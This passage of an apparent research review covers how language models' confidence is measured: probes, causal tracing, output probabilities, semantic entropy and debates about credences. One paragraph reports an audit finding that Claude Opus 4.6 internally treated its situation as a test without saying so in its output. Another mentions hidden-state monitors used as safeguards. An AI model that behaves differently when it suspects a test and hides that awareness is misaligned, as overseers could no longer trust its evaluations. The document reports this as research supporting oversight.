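The team then replaced the answer's tokens with averages to stop the model from assessing the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at a single layer, recovered part of the lost confidence. They also moved this hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the drop was larger than the change caused by swapping states between two high-confidence answers. The hidden state at the line break therefore probably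 holds more than the content of the answer.

Finally, the team used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked the flow of information between chosen positions. When they cut the final colon off from the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, the same as in a control. When they cut the colon off from the line break, the rating changed in about 21%.

These experiments are good evidence that Gemma assesses an answer before anyone asks for its confidence, stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it later. They give less evidence about how much of the confidence comes from this stored result. The effect was modest, with a change in 21% of trials against 10% in the control. With the longer prompt, the same cut had no measurable effect, perhaps because the information can also pass through the hundred or so tokens in between. The team describes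 the stored assessment as the dominant route in the settings they studied but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, however, ablating the line break had little effect because the written reasoning held the same information.

The stored assessment contains information beyond the output probability. Six measures based on output probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38.0%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

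### Shared components and two sources of information

Teplica and colleagues examined whether a model's uncertainty about a fact depends on the same components as its recall of the fact. They asked eight models each question 32 times and trained a probe on the last layer's hidden states to predict the share of right answers. Then they blanked out the subject of a question, restored hidden states one location at a time, and compared the recovery of the answer with the recovery of the probe's reading. If the two depend on the same components, they should recover in proportion:

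(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_intact − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_intact − p_blanked)

Here m is the probability the model gives to the first token of the right answer, and p is the probe's reading. Under the rule, if restoring one location brings m halfway back, p should also come halfway back. In most cases, the rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m. Zeroing one layer at a time gave a looser match, with a median of 33%, but the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

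The team concludes that, for factual recall, a model's uncertainty comes mainly from the process that produces the answer and involves little separate machinery. However, their probe reads the last layer, which the model also uses to produce its answer, so damage to the answer could affect the probe even if the model computed no assessment of its own. The patching tests also excluded questions where the right answer's first token had a probability of 5% or less, which include the model's most confident mistakes.

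A probe can also draw on different information for different answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on 12 models, then blocked information in the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", from reaching later positions. For some answers, which the team calls question-anchored, the probe's prediction flipped. For the others, which they call answer-anchored, it hardly changed. It also stayed nearly the same when they gave the model only its own answer without the question, so for these answers the probe cannot be measuring whether the answer fits the question.

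Question-anchored answers were right more often and tended to concern better-known subjects, while answer-anchored ones were more common for obscure subjects, where a user most needs a warning. A reading of 0.7 could reflect a link between question and answer in one case and only the plausibility of the answer's wording in another. A second probe could distinguish the two kinds of answer from unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for the three models reported. Knowing where a probe's information comes from can also improve the probe. Luo and colleagues used the second probe's readings to strengthen or weaken the flow of information from question to answer during detection. For Llama 3 8B on the Natural Questions dataset, this raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.702 to 0.791.

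### Features for familiar names

Researchers have traced part of how a model computes confidence to components with a recognisable meaning. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found features that become active when a prompt names a basketball player, film, city or song that the model knows facts about, and others that become active for names it doesn't know. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions it could answer, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about people it had no information on.

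*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from more readable features. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, and tested it by intervening on the original model. When a user asks a question, features for declining to answer are active by default. The name of a famous person such as Michael Jordan activates "known" features that suppress them, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known" features, so the features for declining stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

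The mechanism also explains a mistake that the researchers did not induce. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model recognised his name well enough to suppress its default refusal, although it could not recall a specific paper. The "known" feature would have been high even though the answer was wrong. That reading would have been an accurate measure of something that controls the model's behaviour, but the feature responds to whether the model recognises the person, and the user needs to know whether it can recall the paper.

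### Translating hidden states into text

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their tracing graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Fully explaining networks has proved hard. Translating hidden states into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet trust them as the main safeguard.

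One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

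Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about full explanation. The working hypothesis of *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. If this holds for language models, tracing confidence may become much easier, though knowing what single neurons respond to would not by itself explain how they combine to produce a confidence.

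Several tools now put hidden states into words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It uses Jacobians averaged over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's later states would change if a number in an earlier state changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts hidden states into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

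In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in text and a second copy to rebuild the hidden state from that text. Both copies received a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state was to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Because the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, they might contain false details that do not hinder the rebuilding. The team checked its main cases with independent methods.

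An activation oracle answers questions about another model's hidden states. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, studied whether such answers come with a usable confidence. They used models that earlier researchers or they themselves had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. They took the hidden states h from the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me" and added them to the oracle's own hidden states r at an early layer:

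new r = r + s × ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. With s at its normal value of 1, the formula rescales h to the length of r without changing its direction, which keeps the numbers in a range suited to the oracle. The oracle then has to name the secret word. Each oracle was tested in 6,000 trials, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question.

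The four oracles were right in 17% to 65% of trials, and accuracy depended heavily on which layer the hidden states came from. One oracle was right 41% of the time with states from three quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% with states from halfway. Asking an oracle for its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, although the right answer came up in 75% of 20 repeated samples and the wrong one in 10%. Agreement between samples gave the best-calibrated confidence when the oracle had to write its answer freely. When the researchers could list all 20 possible words, scoring each one directly improved accuracy and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

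A text description of a hidden state needs its own calibration before anyone can use it to calibrate something else. Even a perfectly calibrated oracle would estimate only the chance that its description of the hidden state is correct. If the hidden state encodes a false belief, an accurate description will repeat that belief.

### Signals that drive behaviour but not accuracy

The main difficulty with tracing is that a signal can control a model's behavior and still be a poor guide to the truth. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, first without an option to decline and then with one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its rescaled output probability from the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than question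 difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to decline.

To test for a causal effect, the team steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the 1,000 questions. They built the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions in a separate set. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

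| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered to low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Steered to high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

The second and third columns are calculated from the rates the team reports. About half of the extra answers Gemma gave under high-confidence steering were right, compared with 59.2% of the answers it still gave under low-confidence steering. The signal strongly affected whether the model answered, but using it to select which questions to answer was only slightly better than not selecting at all.

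The experiment is also less direct evidence about confidence than it appears, because the team measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. A direction built from this difference could change how often the model declines even if it represented only a tendency to decline.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma's hidden states just before it answered. These states explained 58% of the variance in the rescaled output probability and 39% in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the hidden states barely improved predictions of the other. Yet a probe on the same hidden states predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the output probability's 0.62. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even though it was worse than the output probability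 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The low figure may be partly due to the test set, SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions. The trivia probe from Xi and colleagues also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones on a later version of that set. Signals of this kind can do better on easier questions. But the result shows that finding the quantity behind a model's decisions does not establish how often the model is right when that quantity is high. Researchers still have to check it against marked answers, as they would a probe.

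### Comparing a signal with an ideal observer

In simple tasks, researchers can ask for more than a correlation with correctness. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's signal behaves like the confidence of an ideal observer. They showed models images and asked, for example, which of two patches had more contrast. An ideal observer forms an impression d of the difference between the patches:

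d = Δ + ε

Here Δ is the true difference and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and the further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right. If ε follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average distance of d from zero is as follows.

| True difference Δ | Right choices | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
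| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the task gets easier, confidence rises on right choices and falls on wrong ones. When the true difference is large, an error happens only if noise pushes d past zero, and d usually lands just on the other side, so confidence is low. A score that merely correlates with correctness need not show this pattern.

The team used the gap between the logits of the two answers as a stand-in for d. A model always gives the same logits for the same image, so they varied details such as the position of the patches while keeping the true difference fixed. As the true difference grew, the gap in Qwen 2.5 7B widened on right choices and narrowed on wrong ones, as predicted. Three other models showed the same pattern, except that Gemma 3 12B's gap stayed flat on wrong choices in one task. The pattern also appeared when models had to recall which of two cities has more people, even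 though Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time.

In a second stage of the contrast task, the team told the model to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, and the ones it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so it ranked its answers well but applied a threshold that was far too strict. Its behaviour followed an internal signal closely, but a user who assumed that a withheld answer had less than a 60% chance of being right would usually have been wrong.

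The evidence was weaker on a harder task, in which the models answered questions about blurred pictures of several objects. The logit gap still helped predict which answers were right, but on wrong answers it did not shrink as the pictures got clearer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues note that nobody knows how the evidence in such a picture should combine into a decision, so they cannot tell whether the signal differs from an ideal observer's or their simple account of the task is wrong.

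Even in the simple tasks, the pattern doesn't show that the gap is a probability. The gap could measure the strength of the evidence without allowing for its reliability. The same gap would then mean a lower chance of being right on noisy images than on clear ones, so a scale set on clear images would be overconfident on noisy ones. To test this, researchers would have to vary the strength and reliability of the evidence separately. They wouldn't need to look inside the model, because the gap between two logits can be calculated from the output probabilities alone.

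## The case that outputs already carry the information

Most of the evidence for probes comes from comparing them with the confidence a model states in words. Researchers who think the outputs already contain the information consider this test too easy. The outputs also include the probabilities of the words the model wrote and of likely alternatives, the answers it gives when asked again, and the text of the answer. They argue that if someone combines and rescales these signals as carefully as they would train a probe, reading the hidden states adds little.

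For a one-word answer, the outputs can't contain more information than the hidden states, because the model computes them from the hidden states. A model that has to answer YES or NO chooses by its margin m, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO:

m = u·h

Here h is the final hidden state, and u is the model's list of weights for YES minus its list of weights for NO. The model answers YES when the margin m is above zero. The margin has the same form as a probe's w·h + b, but its weights come from the model's training and b is zero. Computing the margin from the hidden state can lose information about the right answer, and so can reducing the margin to one word, but neither step can add any. A good enough probe should therefore match or beat the margin, and the disagreement is about how large the difference is.

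### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much information disappears at each step. They built 600 logic problems from 30 patterns of deduction in 20 subject areas, and asked models whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed the meaning, for example by adding "not". A few rearranged the same words, for example to change which part of a piece of software passed its tests.

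Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though the team always tested it on a pattern of deduction missing from its training set. The model's own margin for YES over NO had an AUROC of 0.887 without training a probe, so much of what might look like hidden knowledge was already available in its outputs. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but the model always answered YES because all 1,200 margins were above zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it.

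Villuri and colleagues then moved the threshold so that the model answered YES only when its margin exceeded about 2.9, a value they fitted on 29 patterns and tested on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. They got the same result without marked answers by treating the higher half of the margins as YES, although this works only for someone who knows that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero, changed the ranking only moderately, and brought accuracy to 81.9%.

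The offset also explains much of the effect of wording. Across five models and 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied far less. But a threshold fitted to one phrasing did not transfer well to phrasings with a very different offset, where the small model's accuracy was only 63% to 75%. The ranking itself could fail when models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for "supported". With one order of options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the sign would correct this, but shifting the threshold would not.

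The small model already answered YES almost every time before it was trained on human preferences, so that training did not cause its bias towards YES.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A model whose answers are no better than chance could be in any of three situations. Villuri and colleagues distinguish them by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
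|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

"Absent" here means only that a linear probe found no further information. On the logic problems, the smallest model's main problem was miscalibration, but the probe also found some information that the output margin didn't reflect. In larger models, the difference between the margin and the probe nearly disappeared.

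| Model | Answers right | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The largest model answered less accurately than the middle one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2% accuracy.

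The shrinking difference is the best evidence in the study that outputs are enough, but part of it is a ceiling effect. An AUROC of 0.980 means that 2% of pairs are in the wrong order, so no probe could have improved on it by more than 0.020. The probe corrected about two thirds of the misordered pairs in the smallest model and about 40% in the largest. It was also more accurate in the smallest model, where it was right on 89.8% of conclusions and the repaired margin on 81.0%, so it made little more than half as many errors. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the middle model judged wrongly, but wrong on about 30 that the model had judged correctly.

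The team built a second task to rule out clues in the wording. An ant takes a few steps on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another ant, so the model can't judge the statement from its wording alone. On paths of four to six steps, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581, which the team counts as no signal. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. That difference of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic test, and it appeared when the model had only partly worked out the answer. Support is hardest to judge in such cases, so the result weakens the claim that outputs are enough.

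On the logic problems, by contrast, much of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone. A probe without the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them, because negated conclusions often sound implausible. For conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the hidden states did contain information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

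All the models in this study have at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks are artificial. The study also does not overturn the advantage Gekhman and colleagues found for their probe on factual questions, since they had already compared the probe with output probabilities.

### The advantage depends on the comparison

A weak baseline can make hidden states look much better than outputs. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took fifty questions with known answers and subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They then scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. On tests of science and general knowledge, this method picked the right answer up to 32 percentage points more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's words. But the baseline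 gives the model only one answer at a time, and unusual wording lowers the probability of a correct answer as much as that of a wrong one.

Lettered options would reduce the problem of wording, since the model would only have to output a letter. The letter probabilities would therefore be a harder baseline for the direction to beat.

The direction's largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. People often write down misconceptions, so a model that predicts text well may give them a high probability, as with the claim about sugar and hyperactive children. Word probabilities picked the right TruthfulQA answer for only 29% to 40% of questions, while directions built from fifty TruthfulQA questions picked it for 72% to 81%. A direction built from science questions gained only 5 to 13 points over word probabilities in the three smaller models, so the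 large gain required examples from the same test. Some of that gain may come from the way the test phrases its correct answers. A classifier trained on the words of the same fifty examples would help show whether it does.

Such text-only classifiers can outperform probes. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was right with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without a probe.

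The words of a question can be enough to predict whether a model's sampled answers will disagree. Ghosh and colleagues, who fixed their main hypotheses and pass marks in advance, later compared their probes with a TF-IDF classifier, which counts the words in a question and gives rare words more weight. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the classifier predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe. This comparison used the earliest layer at which each probe became informative, usually the first or second. At the best layer, all 11 probes beat the classifier, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Picking the best of 21 depths on the same questions inflates the probes' scores a little, but probably not enough to explain the larger gaps. The early-layer result undermines the claim that a model assesses its own recall in its first layers, but it is much weaker evidence against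 probes placed at better layers.

Words help predict whether an answer is correct because they reveal which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with baselines that include a question's category, a rough guide to its difficulty. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline, and made them 2.5 points worse among obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test splits. The paper gives a reason to expect little improvement. A model's own processing determines whether it declines a question, so its hidden states must encode that decision, but whether an answer is right also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

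### Adding hidden states to everything else

A fairer test gives a classifier all the output signals first and then adds the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They used five groups of signals: the answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and token probabilities together with agreement between samples. They trained one classifier on each group, combined the five scores, and measured how much the AUROC rose when they added a sixth score from a probe.

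In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to recall the catalogue numbers of computer attack techniques and software weaknesses. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The table shows the results, which for the multiple-choice test are those from the fullest set of text signals.

| Task | Model | Outputs only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
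| Recall | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Presenting the catalogue numbers to the probe in a different way raised Qwen's gain on recall to 0.004. The recall gains are very small because the outputs already put nearly all the pairs in the right order. In all four rows of the table, the gain is between 14% and 17% of the pairs that the outputs put in the wrong order.

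Memorization could also explain the near-perfect output score on recall. The task was to detect invented catalogue numbers, and the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data. The number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so a classifier could do well by memorizing which numbers were fake. That would not help with a claim it had never seen. The multiple-choice results are the better guide. In those, a probe alone did slightly better than all five groups of output signals combined.

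Li and colleagues also show that an incomplete baseline exaggerates the value of hidden states. Llama usually explained its choice, and leaving this explanation out of the output signals raised the apparent gain from hidden states from 0.039 to 0.060.

The same thing happened in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), which used physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly for every floor area, but the probability it gave to the right answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest area and the largest. The team counted a set as sensitive if this probability fell by at least about 40% from the first version to any other. Half of the 140 sets they labelled were sensitive.

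A probe reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, easily beating a classifier that used the prompt's words (0.651). But a classifier given only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 sets were too few to tell which was better. Mishra and colleagues recommend that every probe study include such a comparison, with a baseline fitted to the same marks and scored on the same resampled data. They predict sensitivity, which differs somewhat from correctness, since a model can be sensitive to floor area and still answer every version correctly.

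Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, estimated how much of a probe's signal duplicates the model's outputs. His probes predicted the model's loss at each token, which measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the probes' readings had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.289 after he controlled for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the hidden state, and to 0.211 after he also controlled for the entropy of the output. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation. These results suggest that a high raw probe score mostly reflects what the output probabilities already show, though the figure may differ for factual answers because loss on the next token isn't the same as error in a claim.

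### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling is the output signal that has done best against probes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the usual way of scoring it, semantic entropy, in 2023. After grouping the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model, the tester computes

SE = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers the question about coal coke ten times. If six answers say 24.8 million Btu, three say 28.0 and one says 26.0, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The grouping solves the problem that "24.8" and "about 24.8" compete with each other for output probability.

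A probe reads what the model has computed by one point in the text, whereas ten sampled answers come from ten further runs of computation, so the argument that outputs can't contain more information than the hidden states doesn't apply here. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, sampling agreement was the best signal for separating right answers from wrong ones, with 1.24 times the resolution of the probe. They had predicted that it would also be the best calibrated, but that prediction failed because the three signals' calibration errors were too similar to tell apart.

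These figures can also count in favour of probes. The probe in that audit learned to predict disagreement between samples, and it kept about 81% of sampling's resolution after a single pass over the question. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, put the computation needed for semantic entropy at five to ten times that of generating one answer, which makes the method too slow for many services that must respond within about a second.

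Semantic entropy misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, and a probe trained to predict it inherits this limitation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on proxies for entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones in pairs from TruthfulQA. Its main probes were trained on correctness labels instead. A probe has to be trained on labeled answers to catch mistakes that sampling misses.

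### Reading a different model

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information that any model can get by reading the question, such as its subject, from private information, such as whether a particular model recalled the fact. If a model's hidden states contain private information about what it knows, they should predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. The paper's test compares a probe on the answering model's hidden states with a probe on a different model's, both predicting whether the answer is correct. To the extent that the second probe matches the first, its predictions probably rely on public information.

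*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison without hidden states, by asking models to judge whether an answer is right. Across five judging models and five answering models, with no extra training, models were not consistently better at judging their own answers than other models' answers. This is evidence against private knowledge that a model can express when asked, but it doesn't rule out private knowledge that only a probe could detect.

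Rathmayr and colleagues apply this idea using a separate model, the observer, which reads source passages, a question and another model's response but generates no text. A probe on the observer's hidden states estimates whether the response contains anything the passages don't support, which is different from whether the response is true. On 2,700 responses from six models, probes on four observers had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894. A service could use such a probe with any model, including one whose hidden states only its developer can read.

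This result partly supports both sides. The responding model's hidden states were unnecessary, since an observer model could judge the response from its text alone. But the observer's own output was a poor substitute for its hidden states. When the team asked each observer whether the response contained unsupported material and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on one.

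Training may explain most of the probe's lead over the observers. The probe learned from 15,090 responses marked by people, while the observers saw no examples. LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier trained on the same marks, had an AUROC of 0.864, which reduces the probe's lead to between 0.015 and 0.030. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each caught errors that the other missed. Probes have a similar advantage in many comparisons with stated confidence, because only the probe has seen marked answers.

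### What hidden states still add

Small average gains can matter if they come from catching errors that a model makes with high output probability, since a monitor of output probabilities will miss these. In Carmichael's tests on question answering, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text, and not on the task, caught about one in eight of these confident errors when it flagged 20% of cases. That is a modest share to catch with so many flags, but it could be useful in a system that runs commands or advises patients.

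A probe that improves on the outputs in one model may not do so in another. Carmichael found a clear signal beyond the outputs in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama but not in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. In Pythia, a family of models trained in a uniform way for research, the versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads developed the signal early in training and then lost it, even as they got better at predicting text. Anyone relying on a probe would have to measure how much it adds in each new model.

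A probe needs far less computation than semantic entropy, but the output probabilities need no extra computation, and they require no marked answers unless someone wants to rescale them. Some companies offer a model through an interface that shows only its text, so nobody outside the company can use a probe or the margin. Developers could also train a model to state calibrated confidence, which would put more of the information in the text.

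Probes can also predict whether a model will answer correctly before it writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states taken once the model had read a question. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. A service could use this prediction to send a question to a larger model without first generating a bad answer, and Sarfati and colleagues used early probe readings to skip reasoning that a model didn't need. However, next-token probabilities are available at the same point, and in the physics study they predicted sensitivity about as well as the probe.

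An early reading estimates how likely this model is to answer this question correctly. It can't measure the support for a particular claim, because the model hasn't made the claim yet. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to choose between models of different sizes on a local device, finds that hidden states after the answer predict correctness better than those before it. This would be expected if the later states also reflect what the model wrote.

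Hidden states may have their clearest advantage over outputs while a model is still reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures them early in the written reasoning, before the text states any answer. Across different questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included each question's difficulty. But they could still be used to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, where difficulty is equal.

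## The case that there may be no such quantity inside

Researchers who favour probes, tracing or output signals disagree about where to look for a model's confidence, but they all assume it exists. Sceptics question that assumption. How much their arguments matter depends on whether researchers claim that a score measures belief, measures support or only predicts errors. An argument can refute the claim that a score measures belief without refuting the claim that it predicts errors.

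### Do models have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A person who thinks 70 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has a credence of about 0.7 in rain. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street examine what researchers mean when they call a model 70% confident, whether models have credences, and whether the usual methods would detect them.

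They argue that researchers mean such statements literally. Researchers also describe models as confident in facts about films and cities, so the statements can't be shorthand for next-word probabilities. Many of these researchers want honest models, and they warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that could differ from the confidence it expresses, so the statements can't just describe a useful number that researchers extract from the model, whatever lies behind it. The claim that a model is 70% confident could therefore be false even if its numbers are perfectly calibrated.

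Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. By a credence they mean a real state that, together with preferences, causes behaviour, rather than the economist's mathematical summary of someone's choices. Suppose a model moves through a simulated building with text commands and then describes the layout correctly. Credences about where the rooms are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in text about buildings. The success of probes doesn't show that models have credences either, because a probe could also beat chance if hidden states encoded how much the model wanted each statement to be true, provided that the wanted statements were true more often than the others. A model might also mark statements as true or false with no degrees in between.

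Even if models have credences, the usual methods might miss them. Keeling and Street discuss stated confidence, sampling agreement and output probabilities, but not probes. A single stated confidence depends partly on chance, since the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling agreement averages out the chance variation but depends on the user's settings, such as temperature. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose "24" and "28" are the only possible answers, and the logit for "24" is higher by 1. The model answers "24" in 73% of samples at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The model is the same at all three temperatures, so presumably its credence is too.

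A user could avoid this distortion by keeping the temperature used in training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. Even then, Keeling and Street see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. For example, a person who is 70% sure the answer is 24 may well say "24" every time.

Output probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to tokens while credences belong to claims. The most careful rule that Keeling and Street consider asks the model whether a claim X is true, then adds up the probabilities of all the ways to say yes and all the ways to say no:

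credence in X = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They reject this rule because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also indicate how likely the claim is. If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.50 to "probably", the formula returns 0.75 and leaves out the most likely reply. There is no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the probability that the word expresses.

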